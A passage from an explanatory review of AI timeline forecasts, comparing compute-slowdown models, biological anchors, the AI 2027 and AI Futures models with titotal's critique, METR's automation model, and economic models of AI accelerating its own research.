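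The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. The lead-time estimate assumed that OpenAI's computing stock would grow 2.2-fold a year, but Epoch AI now finds that compute spending is growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. These figures include inference, so training budgets may not have grown at the same rate.

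### From slower compute to shorter time horizons

How much a compute slowdown would delay AI capabilities is the subject of a model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on effective compute, the product of training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A. They also assume that A improves only as fast as experiments allow:

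dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is the compute that developers use for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If E grows exponentially, A eventually grows at λ/β times the rate of E. A slowdown in compute therefore slows the growth of both training runs and algorithmic efficiency.

Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and compute both grew roughly exponentially. In the model, this can happen only if each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The exponential growth rate of horizons is therefore proportional to that of compute. If compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year, its exponential rate halves, and horizons take twice as long to double.

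Whitfill and colleagues tested the constant factor on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use similar algorithms but different amounts of compute. Ten times as much training compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, although the gains seemed to shrink for the largest models. The researchers do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

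If compute spending follows OpenAI's own projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model's forecast for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress falls after the slowdown. If the gains from compute are shrinking, the delays grow further, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

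### Whether algorithms or inference could compensate

METR expected a smaller effect when it introduced time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts that limits on compute will slow horizon growth somewhat, but that more investment in algorithms will partly offset this. The disagreement is about whether researchers can improve algorithms without a matching increase in experiments.

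Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, in logarithmic terms, the horizon grows at about 0.454 times the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. They put algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year. The table starts from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and shows when the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours.

| Scenario | Compute growth per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Horizon doubling time | One-month horizon |
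|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present trend | 4 times | 3.5 times | 7 months | spring 2028 |
| Compute slows, algorithms do not | 2 times | 3.5 times | 9 months | early 2029 |
| Both slow | 2 times | 1.9 times | 14 months | mid-2030 |
| Algorithms fully compensate | 2 times | 7 times | 7 months | spring 2028 |

To cancel out the slowdown, algorithmic progress would have to double from 3.5-fold to 7-fold a year. That would be hard for researchers who can run fewer experiments than they expected, but 7-fold is well within the 95% interval of the 3.5-fold estimate, which runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

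More human researchers would help only a little. When Whitfill and colleagues add a human staff that grows 1.6-fold a year to their model, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that software progress might accelerate without more hardware if AI systems did the research, a possibility that Whitfill and colleagues rule out by assumption.

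Recent data also cast doubt on strict proportionality. Time horizons have grown 6.9-fold a year since 2023, compared with 3.6-fold over the whole period since 2019. The model could explain this only if compute growth had risen from about fourfold to eightfold a year, which is more than the spending figures for OpenAI and Anthropic imply, even with cheaper chips. Reasoning methods are a more likely cause. The tenfold saving in pre-training compute that Epoch AI attributes to them is a one-time gain, equal to about 20 months of compute growth at fourfold a year.

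The other way to compensate is to use more compute for inference, so that a model works longer on each task. According to *AI in 2030*, developers can keep capability the same by increasing either training or inference compute tenfold and cutting the other roughly tenfold. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference. It could get the same results with 10 units for each, which would reduce the total from 101 units to 20.

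Developers can also make the opposite trade, using more inference to make up for less training. This helps when training runs are limited by data, communication delay or the power available at one site. It helps much less when chips or money are short, because inference uses both and the developer pays again each time someone uses the model. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. But in May 2026 it found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply, so developers who want to use more inference on each task will have to outbid other customers for capacity.

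## Turning a growth model into a date for advanced AI

To get a date from a growth curve, a forecaster also has to choose a threshold, the level at which AI would count as advanced. Some forecasters set the threshold in compute, usually by comparison with the human brain, and estimate when developers will reach it. A newer method is to set it by the length of the tasks AI can complete, and to extend the trend in METR's time horizons until AI could replace a company's programmers. Forecasters using these methods have reached dates decades apart, and their growth assumptions often affected the date more than their choice of threshold.

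### Compute requirements based on the brain

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a human brain performs per second and predicted human-level AI for 2010, the year he expected computers to match that speed. He later changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used similar comparisons to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s.

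A computer as fast as a brain is of little use without the right software. So in 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train a model with the abilities of a brain. She was forecasting transformative AI, which she defined as AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Starting from about 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain, she made six estimates of the compute needed for training, known as biological anchors, and gave each a probability.

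| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to about age 30, or 10²⁴ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short | A brain-sized model that gets feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium | The same model with feedback after minutes to days | 30% |
| Neural network, long | The same model with feedback after weeks to decades | 15% |
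| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All computation by animal nervous systems so far, or 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six estimates were too low. Slower feedback raises the computing requirement because the model has to do more computation before its performance is scored.

Cotra assumed that developers would spend $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025 and double that every two years until it reached 1% of US economic output. She expected computing power per dollar to double about every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the computing power required every two to three years, and she capped the total gain from each. These assumptions gave a median date of 2050.

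| Growth per year | Cotra's assumptions in 2020 | Recent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Training compute | 1.9 times | 4 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.5 times |
| Effective compute | 2.5 times | 14 times |

Cotra was right about hardware prices, but spending and algorithms have advanced much faster than she assumed. On her assumptions, effective compute would grow about 500-million-fold between 2025 and 2050. At recent rates, it would grow that much by about 2032, but developers would then be spending about $5 trillion on a single run, which is hardly plausible. If spending stopped growing at her cap of 1% of output while hardware and algorithms kept improving at recent rates, the same compute requirement would be met by about 2034, some 16 years earlier than on her assumptions.

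The growth rate also affects how much the choice of anchor matters. The evolution anchor is 10¹⁷ times the lifetime anchor. Getting from one to the other would take about 43 years at Cotra's growth rates, but about 15 at the recent rates.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. She had come to think that AI could have a transformative effect by automating research alone, and that developers might be able to train it on tasks with quick feedback.

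### Letting AI do some of the research

Cotra's 2020 forecast did not model AI speeding up its own development. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added this in his 2023 takeoff model. Like Cotra, he based the training requirement on the brain. He also divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and estimated how much effective compute would have to grow to get from AI that can do 20% of those tasks to AI that can do all of them. In the model, each newly automated task frees people to work on the rest, so progress speeds up before AI can do every task.

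With Davidson's own settings, the model's median date for advanced AI was 2040. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency then grew faster than he had assumed, and updating the model for this moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, also includes the wider economy. In the model, output rises as AI automates work, and this pays for more chips and research. With its median settings, the model gives a date of 2034 for advanced AI.

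All three forecasts depend on the brain being a useful guide to how much compute advanced AI will need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that AI and brains use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses is little help in estimating how much the other needs. Developers cannot measure a known algorithm to work out how much compute an unknown one will need. Later training runs support his objection in the case of the lifetime anchor. The largest runs of mid-2025 used about 500 times as much compute as that anchor specifies, yet the resulting models still lacked many of an adult's abilities.

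That result only slightly weakens Cotra's overall forecast, because she gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. The AI Futures Project thinks brain-based forecasts have done surprisingly well compared with others made at the same time. But it now estimates the requirement from trends in AI performance, which involves no comparison with biology.

### *AI 2027* and the superhuman coder

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its timelines model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task that a leading AI company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

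The simpler version of the model extends METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, starting from 15 minutes in early 2025 with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic estimated 1.5 months. Both forecasters gave roughly equal weight to exponential growth and to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

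The table shows how long each curve takes to reach their thresholds, counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Required horizon | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 years | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| Infinite | never | 3.8 years |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. Using Lifland's instead adds 2.4 years to the forecast under exponential growth but only about eight months under superexponential growth. The choice of threshold therefore matters much less for forecasters who expect superexponential growth.

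The full model adds a few months for AI to become fast and cheap enough, then shortens the whole timeline because AI speeds up research. With Lifland's median settings, it forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 under superexponential growth and September 2028 under exponential growth.

### titotal's critique

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, objected that the superexponential curve becomes infinite after a fixed time, whatever the starting horizon. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the curve becomes infinite after 45 months, whether the AI starts with a horizon of one nanosecond or 15 minutes. When a reader reran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, its median date was still 2035.

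The forecasters replied that the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would then be almost 36 doublings short of 15 minutes. Its first doubling would take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years. This answers the objection about absurd starting points. But the date still depends heavily on the 10% reduction, which the original model used without any range of uncertainty, though Lifland later added one.

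The data do little to narrow it. titotal fitted METR's 11 data points with two accelerating curves that had three adjustable parameters each. They matched the data almost equally well, but one became infinite by 2030, while the other had reached a horizon of only a few months. A further comparison used six curves that a forecaster could defend by giving more weight to some data points than others:

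| Curve | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, Jurkovic's settings | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Accelerating but always finite | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

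titotal endorsed none of these curves, and the forecasters agreed that many different curves fit the data. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project still placed full automation of coding in the future. If a 1.5-month horizon is enough for it, the curves that reach that level in mid-2026 were too fast. The others remain possible.

The more complex version of the *AI 2027* model had a different weakness. It first forecast when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems, and then estimated how long it would take to get from there to a superhuman coder. The forecasters fitted a logistic curve to past scores, but they chose its ceiling of 2.0 themselves. They reported that ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. titotal pointed out that all of these are above the required 1.5, and that with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never have reached it. The curve affected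 the simulation only indirectly, because the simulation used dates that the forecasters had estimated by judgment, based partly on the fit. They have since dropped RE-Bench from their model.

### The nine-month correction

titotal also ran the model backward and found that it made AI progress in 2025 about 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI. Jurkovic's own estimate of that help was only 3% to 30%.

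The cause was a mistake in the code. Lifland estimated that AI multiplied research speed by 1.1 in 2025 and that a superhuman coder would multiply it by 8.5. Halfway between these two stages, the code used the geometric mean of the multipliers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain above 1. The geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5 is 0.87, which gives a multiplier of 1.87. The code therefore greatly overstated how much AI would speed up research in the years before full automation. When run backward in time, it also gave multipliers below 1, as if early AI had slowed research down.

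Correcting this mistake alone moved the model's median about nine months later. Further corrections and improvements followed, many of them in response to titotal and another reviewer. After all these changes, Lifland's median had moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 had fallen from about 55% to 30%.

The forecasters reject titotal's conclusion that the model was too poor to guide decisions. They argue that people must make plans that depend on when advanced AI arrives, and that a flawed model combined with judgment is better than judgment alone. titotal prefers plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The correction gives both sides some support. Others could find the mistake only because the forecasters had published their code, but readers had already treated the model's dates as careful research.

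### Whether time horizons must become infinite

The forecasters expect superexponential growth mainly because, they argue, an AI that could outperform people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, horizons must grow faster than exponentially at some stage before then.

One dispute is about the success rate. An AI can outperform people on very long tasks and still fail at more than 20% of them, because people often fail at them too. If its success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, its 80% horizon will be finite, though perhaps very long. The original write-up of *AI 2027* conceded this.

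Lifland has since argued that an infinite horizon is more likely. He imagines a programmer who works 100 times as fast as normal and can try a task 100 times before the deadline. If each attempt had a 1.6% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 80% of the time. But the attempts would have to be independent, and the programmer would have to recognize the successful one. Both conditions are hard to meet for a project that takes years, since a mistaken belief about what the customer wants could spoil every attempt.

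People also disagree about what a horizon measures. Some treat it as a measure of difficulty, such as the number of steps in a task. On that view, an infinite horizon makes no sense because there is always a harder task. Similarly, titotal objects that an infinite horizon would literally mean completing a task that takes a person forever. The forecasters reply that their measure is relative to people, so an AI with an infinite horizon would only have to do everything people can do.

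Even if horizons do become infinite, that does not determine when their growth becomes faster than exponential. The trend could stay exponential for years and then jump after a breakthrough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, accepts this possibility. But he argues that since nobody knows when the jump would come, a forecaster should spread its probability over many dates, which has much the same effect on the forecast as gradual acceleration.

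Lifland also has a reason to expect acceleration sooner. Long projects depend on planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes, and these skills carry over from one project to another. Going from one-year to two-year tasks may therefore take less new ability than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks. titotal doubts this because AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

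Lifland expects the effect to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. He estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve, and found that the model's formula accelerated too much at short horizons. The theoretical argument therefore supports some acceleration eventually, but not a particular percentage per doubling.

### The AI Futures Model of December 2025

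The AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* model with the AI Futures Model, whose main coding milestone is the automated coder. This milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman coder because the AI can be less efficient. The model still uses METR's time-horizon trend, but it relates horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time. It extends the trend to the horizon an automated coder would need, estimates the effective compute required, and simulates when developers will reach it. Slower chip growth delays the date, and AI that speeds up research makes it earlier.

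For a fair comparison, Lifland used the new model to forecast the old milestone. With his median settings, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The table shows what caused the five-year delay.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before full automation of coding | about 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |
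| Slower expected growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Including the compute needed for experiments | about 1 year |

The two-year item has two causes. First, the old model implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In the new model, each further improvement is harder to find, so the same help from AI speeds up progress less and less. Second, the new model assumes that AI helps less before it can fully automate coding, partly because it corrects the interpolation mistake that titotal had exposed.

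New data contributed much less to the delay than these structural changes to the model did. The 80% horizon had grown more slowly than the old settings implied, but that accounted for only 0.6 years.

Like its predecessor, the new model is very sensitive to the shape of the horizon trend, which depends on a setting the project calls the "doubling difficulty growth factor". A factor of 1 gives exponential growth. Lifland's median estimate while building the model was 0.92, which means each doubling needs 92% as much progress as the one before, with progress measured as the logarithm of effective compute. If the first doubling takes one unit of progress, ten take 7.1 units, twenty take 10.1, and infinitely many take 12.5.

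This setting can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. When a member of the AI Futures Project raised it to 0.99 and left the other settings at their defaults, the forecast date was January 2040. Lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months gave almost the same date.

Kokotajlo's settings gave a date of 2029. When he changed only the trend, from superexponential to exponential, the date moved to 2034. When he also used a doubling time of about four months, in line with recent models, it became 2030. A forecaster can reject superexponential growth and still expect an automated coder soon if the recent pace lasts. Kokotajlo doubted that it would, because he too attributed it to a temporary expansion of reinforcement learning.

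Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagreed about the required horizon, which Kokotajlo set at three years and Lifland at about 125. If the doubling time stayed at 5.5 months, their estimate at the time, AI would reach Lifland's horizon about two and a half years after Kokotajlo's.

Both forecasters also adjusted the model's dates by judgment. Kokotajlo added a year. Lifland added about a year and a half, mainly because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes and because it left out possible shortages of training data. He had also chosen a later date than the one given by the *AI 2027* model, whose errors turned out to bias it toward early dates.

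### METR's model with eight parameters

METR considers the time horizon too poorly defined to determine the growth factor. Its alternative model, from February 2026, leaves out time horizons and forecasts the fraction f of AI research tasks that AI can do. The model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

In this model, people work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, and AI completes its own tasks fast enough that they never cause delays. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks, people can put 1/(1 − f) times as much effort into each of the others. That is twice as much effort when AI does half the tasks, and 100 times as much when it does 99%. Research speeds up by less than this, because extra labor has diminishing returns and experiments also need compute.

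The fraction f follows a logistic curve, but one that rises with the logarithm of effective compute instead of with time:

f = 1 / (1 + (E½/E)^v)

Here E is effective compute, E½ is the level of E at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. METR assumes AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026. It puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

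METR assumes that in early 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. The table gives a rough calculation of the date. It holds this growth rate constant and starts from 37.5% automation, the middle of METR's range.

| Value of 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed for 99% automation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,100-fold | around the end of 2028 |
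| 2.85 (middle of the range) | 2-million-fold | autumn 2031 |
| 4.2 | 2-billion-fold | spring 2034 |

In the full model, automation speeds up research, but compute growth slows after 2029. These effects partly offset each other, and the model's median date for 99% automation is 2032. By 2035, research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

METR is deliberately cautious in assuming that AI never automates every task, that researchers cannot replace a bottleneck task with other tasks, and that time horizons do not grow superexponentially. But compute substitutes for labor more easily in its model than in the AI Futures Model, which favors earlier dates.

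Only two parameters, 1/v and how quickly software improvements become harder to find, change the median much. Setting either one near its pessimistic end delays 99% automation to around 2034 to 2036, and METR finds that a date after 2036 requires setting both there. It concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress meets a major obstacle or someone deliberately slows it.

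That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. METR calls the parameter ranges educated guesses, and its researcher spent only about 15 hours on the model. He also says his overall view is more uncertain than the model's results. METR could not usefully test the model on earlier years, because AI did very little of the research before 2025. The formula also assumes that automation keeps approaching 100% as effective compute grows. If some research tasks need an ability that more effective compute does not provide, automation could level off at, say, 80%, and the early record would look much the same.

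Still, the model gives a date in the early 2030s even without superexponential horizons, as long as present growth continues for another five or six years and automation keeps pace with effective compute.

### How the dates changed in 2026

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

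Kokotajlo and Lifland both shortened their estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5, because METR's revised task suite showed faster growth and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued it. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the required horizon from three years to one.

Going from a two-hour horizon to a working year takes ten doublings. If the doubling time stays constant, a value of 4 months instead of 5.5 makes the forecast date 15 months earlier. Lowering the required horizon from three working years to one makes it about six months earlier, at the 4-month doubling time.

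By August the AI Futures Project had serious doubts about relying on horizons at all. It was unsure which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Disagreements about superexponential growth could also still lead to vastly different dates. It therefore added two other ways to estimate what an automated coder would need, one based on AI revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI.

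The simplest uplift forecast assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

| Assumption | Automated coder |
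|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | spring 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 instead of 20 | autumn 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months instead of 5 | late 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | spring 2030 |

Present uplift matters most here, and researchers can in principle measure it, but the evidence so far conflicts. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. METR's study found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The surveyed employees may exaggerate the benefit, but that would distort the growth rate only if the exaggeration changed over time.

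The threshold is open to question too. One reader objected that making programmers 20 times as fast does not show that AI can work without them. By METR's formula, an uplift of 20 means AI does 95% of the work. The project expects AI to take over the remaining 5% gradually, but the uplift trend alone does not show that it will.

Revenue is a less direct measure. The project assumes that the leading AI company's revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, as it has so far, and then estimates how much revenue an automated coder would bring in. But revenue can also rise because a company devotes more of its chips to customers or raises its margins, even if its models don't improve.

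Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from estimates based on horizons, uplift and revenue, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three estimates rely on the same simulation of compute and research, and the forecasters chose the parameters for each. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored parameters that fit their existing views.

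Overall, the August dates were slightly earlier than those in April. According to a reader who quoted the AI Futures Project's website, Kokotajlo's uplift-based forecast had a median of October 2027 and an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031. The full model reaches the milestone sooner than the simple calculation because the gain doubles faster as AI approaches full automation. Another member of the team, Brendan Halstead, thought his version of the model was overconfident, so he lowered its probability of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

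The AI Futures Project also clarified in August that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. The dates leave out delays from regulation or from companies choosing to pause, so anyone who expects such delays would need to add them to the forecast.

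## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

Several of the forecasts above assume that AI will speed up AI research, and that the resulting improvements in AI will speed it up further. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that once machines could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Economists who model this loop find that it can also fade out, because each improvement tends to take more research than the one before. The loop accelerates only if the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the research gets harder.

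### The feedback condition

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI does on a given amount of hardware, and let C be all the research done so far. Suppose that

S = C^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. It is the number of times S doubles when C doubles once. For S to double, C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.

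Now suppose that AI does all the research and the hardware is fixed. Whenever S doubles, the same chips do twice as much research per year. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work at twice the speed, and its length changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and growth is hyperbolic. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 it is subexponential. In the table, the first doubling takes one year. The top and bottom rows use the ends of Forethought's plausible range for r.

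| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | S becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 18,000 years | never |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years | never |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years | after 9.2 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | after 3.4 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 years | after 2.5 years |

Software cannot become infinitely efficient, so a ceiling has to flatten the curve before the date in the last column.

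The rule comes from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. It has the same form as the equation that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used for algorithmic efficiency:

dS/dt = a · E^λ · S^(1−β)

E is all research effort, not only compute for experiments, and a is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and β again measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If λ is 1, adding up progress over time makes S proportional to C^(1/β), so r = 1/β. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research drives growth, but steady growth also needs a rising number of researchers, an increase that comes from outside the model.

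*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) as evidence that industries from farming to semiconductors need ever more research to keep growing steadily. Better AI software, unlike better seeds, produces more researchers for its own field, so AI progress could accelerate even though ideas get harder to find, provided that β is below 1.

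### Estimating the returns to research

When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both tripled every year, which gives r = 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) divides the growth in AI efficiency by the growth in research staff to get 1.07, and compares this with other published estimates.

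| Basis of the estimate | r | Range | S becomes infinite, if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | never |
| AI efficiency, by Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | after 23 years |
| Computer vision, adjusted by Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | after 9.2 years |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | after 7.5 years |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | after 3.6 years |

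Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Much of the disagreement is about how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year for all algorithmic progress combined. If research effort tripled each year, r would be 0.4 at the lowest rate and 2.1 at the highest.

Research effort is hard to measure too. Headcounts include people who do no research. Companies' computing power also grew along with their staff, so it is unclear how much of the progress to credit to each. Tadepalli's figure for staff growth mostly covers the years since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

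Forethought starts from an estimate for computer vision and adjusts it step by step:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training computer vision models | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains also make AI more capable | 2.8 |
| AI also improves after pre-training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers cannot move to larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as the easiest improvements run out | 1.2 |

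The final r is close to 1 only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel out. In the second step, Forethought doubles r, although small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Using those factors instead would make the final r about 1.0 or 1.5, respectively. Leaving out the third step would reduce the final r to about 0.8.

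The fifth step, fixed hardware, may need a larger correction. Tadepalli cites an analysis by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that traced a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to particular innovations. Changes whose benefit grew with the size of the training run accounted for all but a factor of about 2.6. If hardware stopped growing and only the remaining gains continued, efficiency would rise by about 9% a year and r would be 0.1.

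Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reading of the same evidence. Developers may have looked for algorithms that suit larger models because they expected to have more compute, and with fixed hardware they might look for different ones. The historical record can't show how many of those they would find, because compute grew throughout that period.

### Experiments need compute

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, usually by training models. If hardware is fixed, more and more AI researchers have to share the same computing power for experiments. How much this slows them depends on the elasticity of substitution between experimental compute and cognitive labor, the thinking that people or AI systems do.

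Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for an explosion in three cases:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r times the weight of labor in research is above 1 |
| Below 1 | improvements get easier to find as software improves |

If labor and compute have equal weight and the elasticity is 1, r has to exceed 2 for an explosion. Forethought's estimate of 1.2 already includes a deduction for compute, so its threshold remains 1. If the elasticity is below 1, experiments cap research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would require a negative β, but then a constant number of human researchers could have caused one too. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

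To estimate the elasticity, they examined how OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, a 1% change in the relative price went with a 2.58% change in compute per employee. An elasticity of 2.58 would mean that labor can easily replace compute.

Their second model counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. This elasticity cannot be negative in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

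The data are too limited to show which model is better. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct records of research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments is constant in their second model, although the model is supposed to estimate how much that number matters.

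People who expect an explosion reply that researchers can make do with less compute by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping bad ones early and testing ideas on small models. Forethought cites interviews in which AI researchers said a tenfold cut in compute would slow them by 40%. If each further tenfold cut did the same, a researcher with a thousandth of the compute would still work at 22% of the normal pace. A thousand times as many researchers sharing the same hardware would do about 200 times as much research, provided they didn't duplicate each other's work.

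But the interviews covered only the first tenfold cut, and if the elasticity is below 1, later cuts would hurt more. Small experiments help only if their results also hold for large models, which is doubtful if most past gains depended on scale. Whitfill and Wu add that AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments to change the condition for an explosion, because a one-time improvement would leave it the same.

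### Forethought's simulation

Forethought asks how much progress would follow if AI took over all AI research while hardware stayed fixed. It imagines that a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This increases cognitive labor 900-fold, but Forethought expects it to speed up software progress only about eightfold at first, because researchers duplicate work and wait for experiments. The simulation draws its settings at random from these ranges:

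| Setting | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel researchers, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

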